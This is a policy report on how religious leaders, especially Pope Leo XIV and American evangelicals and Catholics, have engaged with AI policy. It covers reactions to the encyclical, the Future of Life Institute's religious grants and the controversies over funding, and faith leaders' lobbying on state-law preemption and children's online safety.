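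Daniel McCarthy, who edits the conservative journal *Modern Age*, has the most relevant advice for anyone who wants Leo to reach the right. In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, he agrees with the pope that a handful of executives have too much power over AI and that technology companies cannot be trusted to set their own limits. But he objects that Leo looks to the United Nations and to vague collaboration between politicians, unions, businesses and scientists, in the language of twentieth-century liberalism. McCarthy thinks the Tower of Babel describes the UN at least as well as AI. He also thinks only a strong, elected president can act fast enough to keep up with the technology, so Leo needs Trump and "needs to learn to speak" the language of Trump's voters.

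McCarthy is probably right about public opinion. In a Fox News poll, most Republicans said they would rather the United States regulated AI independently than coordinate with other governments. A pope who called on America to lead would meet less resistance than one who praises the UN, and he would not have to change his view of human dignity. But a strong president helps only if he wants to restrain AI, and by September Trump was mocking the idea that AI was dangerous. McCarthy himself had lost patience with Leo two weeks after the encyclical, when he wrote in *Pope Leo Courts the Global Left* that Leo was more political than most popes and was "siding with the left".

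Other critics on the right thought Leo had misunderstood the technology. *"The Grand Humbling"*, a round-up in Letters from Leo by an open admirer of the pope, describes the response of Dean Ball, who was the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since left the White House. Ball expects machines to surpass people at the kinds of thinking people value most, which he called "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thought Leo had avoided this prospect by insisting on what AI cannot "really" do, and had put the Church in the awkward position of arguing for European-style regulation. Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute was gentler in *The New Atlantis*, where he admired the encyclical but thought Leo had defined AI mostly by what it lacks and had not come to terms with machines that use language.

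Safety advocates, like Ball, expect AI to become far more capable, though many disagree with him about regulation. The Catholic editor Matthew Walther made the opposite criticism in The New York Times. He called AI "unambiguously evil", wanted the Church to resist it outright, and questioned the decision to put a co-founder of Anthropic on stage at the launch. The Pope would have alienated either man by moving towards the other's position.

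The technology investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed OpenAI, answered an earlier papal statement on AI with a mocking meme, then deleted it after a public backlash, according to TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford. The heads of the largest technology companies mostly kept quiet about the encyclical. Letters from Leo lists Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk among those who said nothing, and interprets their silence as a bet that people will soon forget the encyclical. They may also have seen no advantage in arguing with a pope who is more popular than they are.

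### "Love my woke pope"

Liberals were much more enthusiastic, including many who don't believe in God. Saint Hoax, an Instagram account with more than three million followers, posted a video about Leo's call to "disarm" AI with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Fauria (2026) describes this post and another viral one, whose writer joked about feeling atheism leave their body. A passage from the encyclical that Leo posted on X on 29 May drew 13 million views, according to Zeale, compared with several hundred thousand for his usual posts. The New Republic's *Pope Leo XIV Takes on the Silicon Valley Oligarchy* praised him for attacking technology billionaires and "the politicians who enable them".

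This attention could harm his standing with conservatives. Few people will read the 42,000-word encyclical, and someone who knows it only from a meme about a "woke pope" will reasonably guess that it is left-wing. Journalists unintentionally strengthened that impression. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared the encyclical to Francis's work on climate change, which was a compliment but also a reminder of an issue on which most American conservatives had rejected a pope's advice.

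There is little sign so far that the encyclical itself drove Republicans away. Scanlon reports in *Poll* that in YouGov's survey of 29 May–1 June, favourable views of Leo among all adults exceeded unfavourable ones by 37 points. That was the highest margin of any public figure in the survey and slightly above his 32 points in April. The report gives no figure for Republicans, so gains elsewhere could hide a small loss among them. But the Pennsylvania poll in August, after three months of coverage, did not find the kind of collapse that a new partisan quarrel might have caused.

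Politicians of both parties also found something to like in it. Vance singled out what it said about warfare, while the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar welcomed Leo's call to protect minors (Scanlon, 2026, *Washington Roundup*). Anthony Granado, who meets politicians on behalf of the US bishops, said everyone he had talked to was excited about the pope (National Catholic Register, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). Politicians tend to be courteous to a bishops' representative, so his account is better evidence that they don't want to be seen opposing Leo than that they agree with him.

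The encyclical's broad appeal has a drawback for the safety movement, though, because people can welcome it and still ignore the risks the movement cares about most. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from CSIS, a security think tank in Washington, urges leaders in both parties to take up parts of the encyclical, but also to look away from "the theoretical horizon" and attend to "the people standing right in front of them". Many safety advocates would reply that the risks on that horizon are now only a few years away.

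Leo knows that Americans and others try to claim him for their political side. On a flight back from Peru in November, he told reporters that in some countries "people try to push me to the right or to the left", and insisted that his message is not political. He said he talks about *Magnifica Humanitas* instead, and had done so with Javier Milei, Argentina's populist president, whom many regard as his country's Trump. Milei had once called Pope Francis "the representative of the evil one on earth", but Leo found him open to listening. Leo said they agreed about the value of human life at every stage and that he encouraged Milei to pay more attention to the poor, but he did not mention any agreement about regulating AI.

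Leo will find the same approach harder at home in the United States. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, said in October that the pope would very likely visit the country soon. But Glatz (2026), in *Election cycle will influence when pope heads to US*, reports that the Vatican will consider American elections when it chooses a date. Altieri (2026), in *Will Leo XIV visit the US next year?*, doubts that Leo could keep politics out of the trip whenever he goes.

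## Who pays for religious outreach on AI, and does it cost the messengers trust?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is the best-documented funder of religious outreach on advanced AI. In 2026 it picked 16 religious projects for a programme worth up to $1.5 million, including one from The Gospel Coalition, an influential evangelical organisation. Effective altruists have supplied very little of FLI's money, though enough for critics to link the two. Nobody seems to have measured whether grants like these make churchgoers trust their leaders less, but evangelicals' past quarrels over secular money are a fair guide to what critics will say.

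### What FLI pays for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited non-profits to apply for grants of $30,000 to $300,000 over up to three years in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and FLI favoured projects that could show results within a year. The money could pay for research, polls, workshops, publicity or community organisers. FLI openly sought to "grow and deepen the movement" for AI that serves people as a tool instead of replacing them.

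Applicants also had to name "red lines" that nobody should cross with AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) let them choose the lines but gave as an example the sentence in the 2025 evangelical letter to President Trump about machines "that nobody knows how to control". FLI had published that letter on its website and shared it with journalists, though Perrigo mentions no payment. FLI's name doesn't appear in the text it hosted, so a pastor who received a copy by email would have thought it was the work of Christian leaders alone.

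FLI suggested topics that would appeal to many conservatives. It listed the outlook of Silicon Valley's leaders first, including "the rejection of traditional morality" and the aim of creating an AI god. Next came loss of control and human extinction, then religious liberty, with work and AI companions further down. FLI had good reason to cover so many topics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships.

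Winners may not spend the money on lobbying, political candidates or causes unrelated to AI. US tax law defines lobbying fairly narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation. A church could therefore use an FLI grant for a course on why superintelligence is dangerous, but not to ask members to call their senators about a particular bill. It could make that request with its own money, within limits.

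The 16 winners represent most of the major religions, and only about a third of the projects are aimed mainly at American groups with many conservative members. These are The Gospel Coalition's project, a Latter-day Saint conference in Utah, small-group sessions for evangelical churches, a curriculum for pastors from Wheaton College, and an event in Washington where New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will celebrate Pope Leo's encyclical. Other winners will bring together Islamic scholars in the Middle East, Orthodox theologians in eastern Europe and Hindu thinkers in India. FLI's funding for those projects strongly suggests that it isn't only trying to reach Republican voters. Few of the project summaries mention loss of control. The Wheaton curriculum, for example, is about the "spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI".

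FLI has also made grants outside this programme. FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, an initiative in which Latter-day Saints discuss AI. The initiative's conference later won money from the religious programme too. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". FLI's *2025 Grants* lists both projects among that year's awards.

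The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank rather than a church body, produced the survey in which Trump voters agreed more with Pope Leo about AI than with the investor Marc Andreessen. The grant doesn't make that survey wrong, but anyone who cites it to sceptical Republicans should mention who supports the think tank's work on AI.

FLI also funds Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project that the Institute for Security and Technology and the group AI and Faith launched on 30 October 2025. The organisers named FLI as a funder when they announced the project. They want members of congregations to join the public debate about AI, and they say religious leaders bring "the trust of millions" to it.

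Even the full $1.5 million would be under 6% of the $26.7 million that FLI gave to charitable organisations in 2025, according to its *Finances*. The table lists FLI's grants alongside those disclosed by the ERLC and the University of Oxford, and funding for the University of Notre Dame reported in Heinzekehr's *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good* (2026).

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
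|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 16 religious projects | Up to $1.5 million in all | Education and organising in religious groups |
| FLI | Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | Guiding AI to protect family interests |
| FLI | Faith Matters Foundation | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint discussion of AI |
| John Templeton Foundation | University of Notre Dame | $2.04 million | Courses on human flourishing and AI |
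| John Templeton Foundation | University of Oxford | £1.6 million | Theological research on AI |
| Facebook | ERLC | $50,000 | Research on free speech and religious freedom online |
| Charles Koch Foundation | ERLC | $24,000 | The 2019 evangelical statement on AI |

The Templeton foundation, which funds research on religion and science, made two grants, each larger than the total FLI offered in its religious programme. Lilly Endowment gave Notre Dame about $50 million in late 2025 for faith-based work on the ethics of AI, and the university's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good now makes its own grants to Christian groups. These donors mostly support study and teaching and don't campaign for a ban on superintelligence. A pastor who wants to learn about AI can therefore find help without going to a safety group.

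### Is FLI an effective altruist organisation?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it has no affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, and its accounts mostly support this. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants soon after it started in 2014. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, values his 2021 gift at $665.8 million, while Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*, puts it at $500 million. Buterin gave cryptocurrency whose price was moving sharply, so the gift's value depends on the date used.

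Effective altruist donors have given far less. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI totaling $1.9 million, the last in 2020. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* reports another $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds AI safety. Together, these grants total about 0.5% of Buterin's gift, even at the lower valuation.

The personal connections are closer. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has sat on FLI's board from the beginning, is one of the biggest donors to AI safety and has long moved in effective altruist circles. The movement's opportunities board also advertised FLI's religious grants, in *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, and filed them under "Building effective altruism", among other headings. FLI may have had no part in choosing that label, and AI generated the listing's text, according to a note on the page. But a screenshot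 of the listing would be enough for a hostile journalist to tie the grants to the movement.

*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls FLI an "EA-funded entity". This is misleading because only a small part of FLI's past income came from EA sources.

FLI also refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's own firm, so the complaint that Anthropic is paying for the safety movement doesn't apply to it directly. But Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and so has had a personal stake in the industry. FLI says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, has no part in its decisions and has openly disagreed with some of them. According to Ergin, he dislikes FLI's turn towards politics and regulation and would prefer open-source technology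 that helps people defend themselves, so FLI would probably be doing different work if he controlled it.

### The Gospel Coalition's grant

The pastor Tim Keller and the biblical scholar Don Carson founded The Gospel Coalition (TGC), which holds conferences and runs a leading evangelical website. On 16 September 2026, the evangelical magazine WORLD published *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit*. The nonprofit is almost certainly FLI, which lists TGC among its winners.

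According to FLI, TGC will use the grant to address "theologically sound use of AI" in a podcast, at a retreat for fellows of its Keller Center, at its women's conference and in training for ministry leaders. FLI's list doesn't give individual grant amounts, but FLI's rules imply a grant between $30,000 and $300,000.

The funder, FLI, opposes the race to build superintelligence, but the label "anti-AI" fits it only loosely. It also invited religious groups to imagine good futures with AI and work towards them, including by adopting or developing the technology if they wished. It funded a TGC podcast on how to use AI wisely, which a true opponent of AI would be unlikely to do.

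In June 2026, The Gospel Coalition's *Give to TGC's AI Initiative* was asking readers to help pay for the same podcast, "Silicon Spiritualities", but didn't mention FLI. The omission is not evidence of concealment, because charities often combine gifts from several sources and FLI had planned to notify the winners only in May. But a donor who later saw WORLD's headline could reasonably feel that TGC should have mentioned the grant. The word "confirms" in the headline also suggests that TGC was answering a question about the grant rather than announcing it.

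The case against the grant is that FLI wants to change public policy, TGC reaches pastors who trust it, and listeners can't easily tell whether a podcast episode comes from TGC's theology or FLI's campaign. FLI's terms partly support this worry. They require red lines. They also commit FLI to only one year of a longer grant at first and leave later payments to its discretion, so a recipient who hopes for more money has a reason not to disappoint it. When FLI funded "Unmasking AI", an investigation of the AI industry, it said it had no editorial control over the reporting, but its summary of the TGC grant contains no such assurance.

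The best answer to the charge that FLI bought The Gospel Coalition's (TGC's) views is TGC's earlier work. TGC had already asked its own donors for $350,000, more than FLI's largest possible grant, for work that included testing what chatbots say about Jesus and the gospel. The Keller Center published results from those tests in 2025, months before FLI's deadline. In August 2026 TGC also announced that it would not publish writing produced with AI, saying it did not want "AI's tentacles" on its written work (quoted in Filings, 2026, *Our Line in the Sand on AI*).

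So TGC was uneasy about AI before FLI paid it, but it worried about false teaching and whether a human had written what its readers were reading, and not much about superintelligence. If TGC begins to call for limits on superintelligence during the grant, FLI's influence will be a more plausible explanation.

### Earlier disputes over secular money

In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the pastor Rick Warren, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which called for limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Hewlett Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Pew Charitable Trusts helped pay for it. Opponents focused on Hewlett because it also supports abortion rights and family planning. But evangelical concern about the environment predated this funding. The Evangelical Environmental Network had been active since 1993, and Richard Cizik, who represented the National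 Association of Evangelicals in Washington, said he had changed his mind about climate change after hearing John Houghton, a British evangelical scientist, at a conference in 2002.

A similar argument arose over immigration in 2013, when the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition of church leaders, ran radio advertisements in favour of immigration reform. The National Immigration Forum, a secular group that had received money from George Soros's foundations, helped run and fund the campaign. The campaign's defenders said that none of Soros's money had gone to the evangelical work. That may well be true, but it is hard to prove to a sceptic, because a gift for one purpose can free up money for another.

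Megan Basham, a reporter at the conservative Daily Wire, brought these cases together in her 2024 bestseller *Shepherds for Sale*, where she argued that progressive donors had drawn evangelical leaders to the left. Some of those leaders said she had misrepresented them, including the theologian Gavin Ortlund, whom she had criticised over a video about climate change. The title was also unfair to people who had taken no foundation money and simply disagreed with her.

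Basham has a stronger case when she can point to a grant. The Hewlett Foundation's *Redeeming Babel* records a $500,000 grant in July 2023 for The After Party, a course on politics for church small groups. Live Action, an anti-abortion organisation, quotes her asking whether anyone believes that secular donors would fund such a course "without an eye toward affecting policy". FLI states its aims openly, so the dispute there is about whether the religious group shared them before it received the money.

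She has also criticised Christianity Today, the best-known evangelical magazine, for taking more than $1 million from Hewlett. According to her report in The Daily Wire, grants and donations have grown from about 20% of the magazine's revenue in 2020 to more than half now. Hayden Ludwig of Restoration America, a conservative group, told the site that a recipient that depends on grants like Hewlett's may gradually change its views to keep them coming. The magazine's interim chief executive, Thomas Addington, replied in ChurchLeaders' *Christianity Today Nixes Buyout Offer From Canon Press* that the Hewlett grant was specifically for its public theology work. Earmarking a grant limits what the donor pays for, but the recipient can still fear losing the donor.

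False accusations can also spread. In February 2025, influencers on X claimed that Christianity Today had received $9 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The magazine denied it and explained where its money came from and how it protected its editorial independence (Christianity Today, 2025).

Funders of evangelical groups should expect evangelical journalists to find out about their grants. Years before WORLD took an interest in TGC's grant, it ran an exclusive on what it called a "pro-contraception" grant of $1 million to the National Association of Evangelicals, whose current president, Walter Kim, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

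FLI is a less provocative donor than Hewlett because it works on AI and other large-scale dangers rather than abortion, an issue that intensified several of these disputes. But the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 attacked effective altruism over abortion, among other things. A critic who calls FLI an effective altruist group can therefore bring abortion into an argument about AI.

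### How AI companies court the clergy

AI companies have also dealt with religious leaders, but more often through meetings than grants. Examples include meetings at the Vatican and the Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York. A meeting costs a company very little and may be worth more to it than a grant. Clergy get a chance to influence the people who train AI models, and the company gets to show that it takes ethics seriously. Safety groups benefit in the same way. In autumn 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed "Our visit with Pope Leo XIV" first in the contents of one of its newsletters.

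Business donors have also paid for Southern Baptist work on technology. The ERLC says that the Charles Koch Foundation's $24,000 covered two meetings to develop and launch the 2019 statement on AI, and helped it send the statement to members of Congress. Koch's political network favours light regulation, and the statement called for very little government action, but the grant may not explain this. Southern Baptists had their own reasons to be wary of state power, and the grant arrived on 15 April 2019, four days after the ERLC released the statement, although the foundation may have promised the money earlier.

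Facebook then gave the ERLC $50,000 in October 2020 for a research project on free speech and religious freedom online, when the company badly needed conservative support on that subject. The ERLC spent the money on books, travel, a newsletter and a podcast, among other things. Critics who object to FLI's grant on principle would have to object to this one too, since Facebook had at least as much to gain from what evangelicals said about its business.

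Gloo, the church technology company that worked with Barna on its surveys about AI, has a commercial reason to encourage churches to adopt AI. In November 2026 the president of its AI business, Steele Billings, argued that Christians must take an active part in AI, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*. He may sincerely believe this, just as FLI believes its warnings. There is no clear sign yet of an industry campaign that pays pastors to oppose AI regulation, but political groups with industry money could easily start one.

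### Does the money change what clergy say?

FLI's grants are very unlikely to have created religious concern about AI. The Vatican and the Southern Baptists were writing about AI before ChatGPT existed, and their arguments about work and the image of God are far older than the AI safety movement.

Outside groups may have had more effect on which dangers religious leaders emphasise. When Southern Baptists wrote their own texts, they said almost nothing about losing control of a superintelligent system. Outside groups organised or promoted the efforts that produced the best-known American religious calls for limits on such systems. FLI promoted the letter to Trump and ran the Statement on Superintelligence, while the American Security Foundation hosted the Rome summit, as Christian Daily reported.

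These organisers may have persuaded religious leaders to worry about superintelligence, or found the few who already did. Either way, a senator who sees religious leaders' names under a statement on superintelligence should not assume that their churches would have raised the subject on their own.

FLI is well placed to find out how much its grants change what recipients say about AI. It could compare what its 16 winners say a year from now with what they said before and with what the best unsuccessful applicants say. If the winners start to talk much more about loss of control and the others don't, the grants probably had an effect, which would be a bad sign for a funder that wants independent allies.

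### Would early disclosure help?

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about oneself before an opponent can. In a 1993 study of mock trials, Kipling Williams and colleagues found that jurors judged a side less harshly when it disclosed a damaging fact itself. A pastor who discloses an FLI grant at the start of a course on AI would be doing the same thing, leaving a magazine like WORLD less to expose.

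Disclosing funding probably makes a messenger less persuasive, though. Travis Ridout and colleagues reported in 2015, from an experiment on political advertising, that attacks by unfamiliar groups were less persuasive when people learned about the donors. If both findings hold for churches, a pastor who discloses funding will persuade fewer people than one whose funding stays secret, but more than one whose critics reveal it. Secrecy would then help only if nobody looked, which is a risky assumption when FLI publishes its own list of winners.

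Disclosure does not make a speaker more objective. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and colleagues paid advisers more when the people they advised guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated even more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them permission to. A religious group that discloses a grant therefore still needs editors who are free to disagree with the donor.

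The ERLC's account of its two grants is a fairly good model of what to disclose. It gives each grant's date and amount, what the money paid for, and what the ERLC planned to do with the remaining balance. But the account mentions the 2023 Southern Baptist resolution, so it appeared at least four years after the Koch grant. The Institute for Security and Technology did better on timing by naming FLI when it launched its project.

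Naming the organisation that convenes an event is less informative than naming its funders, because the convener has donors of its own. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, for example, tells pastors who is bringing them together and openly states why: "Pulpits reach where policy can't." Pastors who join should still ask who funds the Alliance, because a reporter will eventually ask the same question.

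Most churchgoers have probably never heard of FLI, so their first impression of a grant will depend on who tells them about it. A critic can accurately say that the money comes from a group with effective altruist ties and a cryptocurrency fortune, while their pastor can just as accurately say that Elon Musk funded the group's first research grants and that it takes no money from AI companies. The congregation is more likely to accept the pastor's description if they hear it first.

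## Have religious leaders changed AI policy?

Religious leaders have probably helped a little to stop the federal government from overriding state AI laws, but nobody has shown that they changed the result of any vote or presidential order. They succeeded mainly when many others, including powerful Republicans, asked for the same thing. They have lobbied most on children, work and weapons, and have had little visible effect on rules for the most capable models.

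A religious leader has influenced AI policy only if he gets a politician to do something the politician would not otherwise have done. A bishop's meeting with a senator shows access, and the senator's later praise for the pope's views on AI shows agreement, but neither proves influence. Influence is hard to prove because politicians rarely say what changed their minds, and most claims of religious influence on AI policy come from church staff or campaigners, who naturally hope their work matters.

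### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Overriding state rules this way is called preemption. Congress had passed very few AI rules of its own, while 38 states adopted around 100 measures in 2025, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025). The Senate then tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state that regulated AI could lose funds for internet access.

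On 23 June a group of faith leaders, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium, drop the broadband condition and oppose any later moratorium. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote. They argued that the people closest to a community often see best what it needs, and that a moratorium would leave AI largely to big technology companies. They wanted protection for children, for workers managed by secretive algorithms and for people depicted in fake pornography. They did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

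The 14 signatories were not an especially conservative group. The most useful one for a Republican senator was probably Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. In its own statement, the association added that people, not machines, are made in the image of God, and it invited readers to write to Congress. The other signatories included an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Eric Sapp, who had advised Democrats on how to reach religious voters. No Southern Baptist official signed, nor did any of President Trump's best-known evangelical supporters.

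Eight days later the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it, because by then its supporters knew they had lost, and even Ted Cruz, its main defender, voted with the majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Cruz but had then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the whole provision. She said the compromise did too little to protect children, creative artists and conservatives from technology companies. The faith leaders were worried about children too, but Blackburn had been working on children's online safety for years before they wrote.

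Other opponents had more obvious power over Republican senators. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans. State attorneys general of both parties and a group of Republican governors also objected. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told The Washington Stand, the news site of the conservative Christian Family Research Council, that the ban ignored the role the founders intended for the states. Republican senators who never saw the faith leaders' letter could easily have heard the same request from their own governors.

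### The defence bill and after

That autumn, at Trump's urging, Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. The coalition wrote again on 24 November, reusing most of its earlier text, under the name Word & Wisdom, a translation of the Greek words in its old name. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a secular group that lobbies for AI safety laws, published the letter, and MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counted 43 signatories.

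The new list had more conservatives on it. They included Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel, a Christian legal group known for opposing abortion and same-sex marriage, as well as a vice president of the group's political arm, an editor at the Baptist ministry 9Marks, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. Conservatives were still a small minority, and 19 of the signatories were rabbis. Three signatories, including Toscano, worked for organisations or projects that received grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2025, and a suspicious Republican could easily have found this out.

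Republican leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers, and other public advocates" had resisted it. Religious leaders have received little other public credit for the result, and this credit came from a group that had promoted their letter.

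The others on that list were influential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts 103 Republicans among the legislators who signed a separate letter. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes another letter from parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans also needed some Democratic support to pass a defence bill, and Democratic opposition alone might have been enough to block preemption.

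Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute up to late November 2026, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
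| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | No court has settled whether the challenges are valid |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose three years of preemption | Trahan now wants stronger state laws to stand |
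| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | Opponents say the commission has no such power |

States can also weaken their own AI laws without federal preemption, and the faith leaders' letters to Congress could not stop Colorado from doing so. Its governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May, while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court.

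In Congress, though, opinion moved a long way toward the faith leaders' position. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills on the most capable models, none of which would override stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The faith leaders had asked for almost exactly this, a federal framework that would strengthen the states' efforts instead of replacing them. But their two letters from the year before are a less likely cause of the shift than the election, which had just given Democrats control of the next House, and a summer of AI security incidents, which had made it harder to argue for fewer rules.

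Pope Leo XIV deserves even less credit for the shift on preemption. Chris Kellerman, a priest who lobbies Congress for the Jesuits, told America magazine that the pope does not take part in the US debate over whether federal law should override state law.

### Did the encyclical move the White House?

The boldest claim is that religious leaders influenced Trump himself. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* points out that Trump shelved an order on AI in May 2026, then signed it on 2 June, eight days after the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*. Anthony Granado, who represents the US bishops in Washington, told the National Catholic Register he considered the order a turning point for the administration.

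The dates don't support the idea that the encyclical was responsible. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May, four days before the encyclical came out. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who pressed him, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

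The final text also suits the industry better than the Church. Companies may volunteer their most capable models for government review before release, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved the order once he felt enough of the industry accepted it. The voluntary scheme provides neither the robust legal frameworks nor the independent oversight that Leo had called for.

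Some American pastors had asked Trump for much more. In mid-May Humans First, a conservative campaign group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, urged him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models. More than 60 Trump allies signed the appeal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More than 30 of them were pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), while WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* puts the number of church leaders at about three dozen. Steve Bannon signed too, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Toscano and Jason Van Beek of FLI.

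This was much closer to what safety advocates had hoped to get from religious messengers. The pastors belonged to Trump's movement and were asking for binding rules on advanced AI, yet the order he signed contains no licence or approval requirement. The campaign also drew suspicion despite their presence. On the day Axios published its story, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had started.

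The administration later became stricter. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought a bill requiring approval before release would in effect write Trump's current practice into law. The pastors may have made that change a little easier for Trump to defend, but security officials had their own reasons to want it, and no official seems to have credited the letter.

### Religious arguments from elected Republicans

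Vice President JD Vance has agreed with the Church on AI more openly than any other senior Republican, but he was already sympathetic to it before the encyclical. In May 2025, a year before its publication, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI but the US government could not, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). After the encyclical, Vance told Air Force graduates to use technology but "never submit to it", as Scanlon reports. This was moral advice, and he announced no new rule for the armed forces.

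Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, an evangelical, has come closer to turning such language into law. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Religious critics say much the same about Silicon Valley's wish to overcome human limits. Later that month he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing. In December Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that God gave rights to human beings and not to machines. He was defending his plans for state AI rules while Trump was trying to discourage such rules.

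Both men could have made these arguments without help from clergy. Hawley has criticised technology companies throughout his Senate career, and DeSantis was drawing on the Declaration of Independence, which any American politician can quote. Their speeches show that a Republican can oppose the industry in religious terms, and even defy the president, without sounding like an effective altruist, but they are not evidence that clergy persuaded either man to do so.

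Church statements could still give Republicans political cover for votes they already wanted to cast. In a 2023 letter published by the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (2024), its president told members of Congress about that year's Southern Baptist resolution and urged them to develop policies that affirm human dignity. Unlike private persuasion, which might leave no trace, cover only works if the politician mentions it in public. There is no well-known case of a Republican defending a vote on AI by citing the resolution or either of the 2025 letters, so these statements probably haven't provided much cover so far.

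### Children, work and weapons

The US bishops have the best access to Congress of any religious group working on AI. In June 2025, six committee chairmen of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (2025) wrote to congressional leaders as "pastors" rather than technical experts and asked for a regulatory framework. Catholic News Agency noted that Congress was not debating comprehensive AI rules at the time, although a proposed moratorium on state AI laws was before the Senate.

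On 16 September 2026, more than a dozen US bishops met members of Congress and asked for guardrails on AI (Scanlon 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*). The bishops' conference also announced a task force to talk to lawmakers and technology leaders. Few lobby groups could get that many senior people into congressional offices in one day, but the timing was poor because members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

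The bishops' main request was for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to add protections for users under 17 and give parents more control. The bill is mainly about social media, but it would also cover some chatbots and recommendation algorithms. The bishops' interest in the bill predates the encyclical. In March 2026 the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (2026) wrote to House committee leaders about it and referred to a 2023 letter on children's online safety.

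The Senate bill has 76 co-sponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but it has been stuck since 2025. It still needs Senate leaders to schedule a vote and the House to accept the result. Another endorsement from a bishop is unlikely to bring about either.

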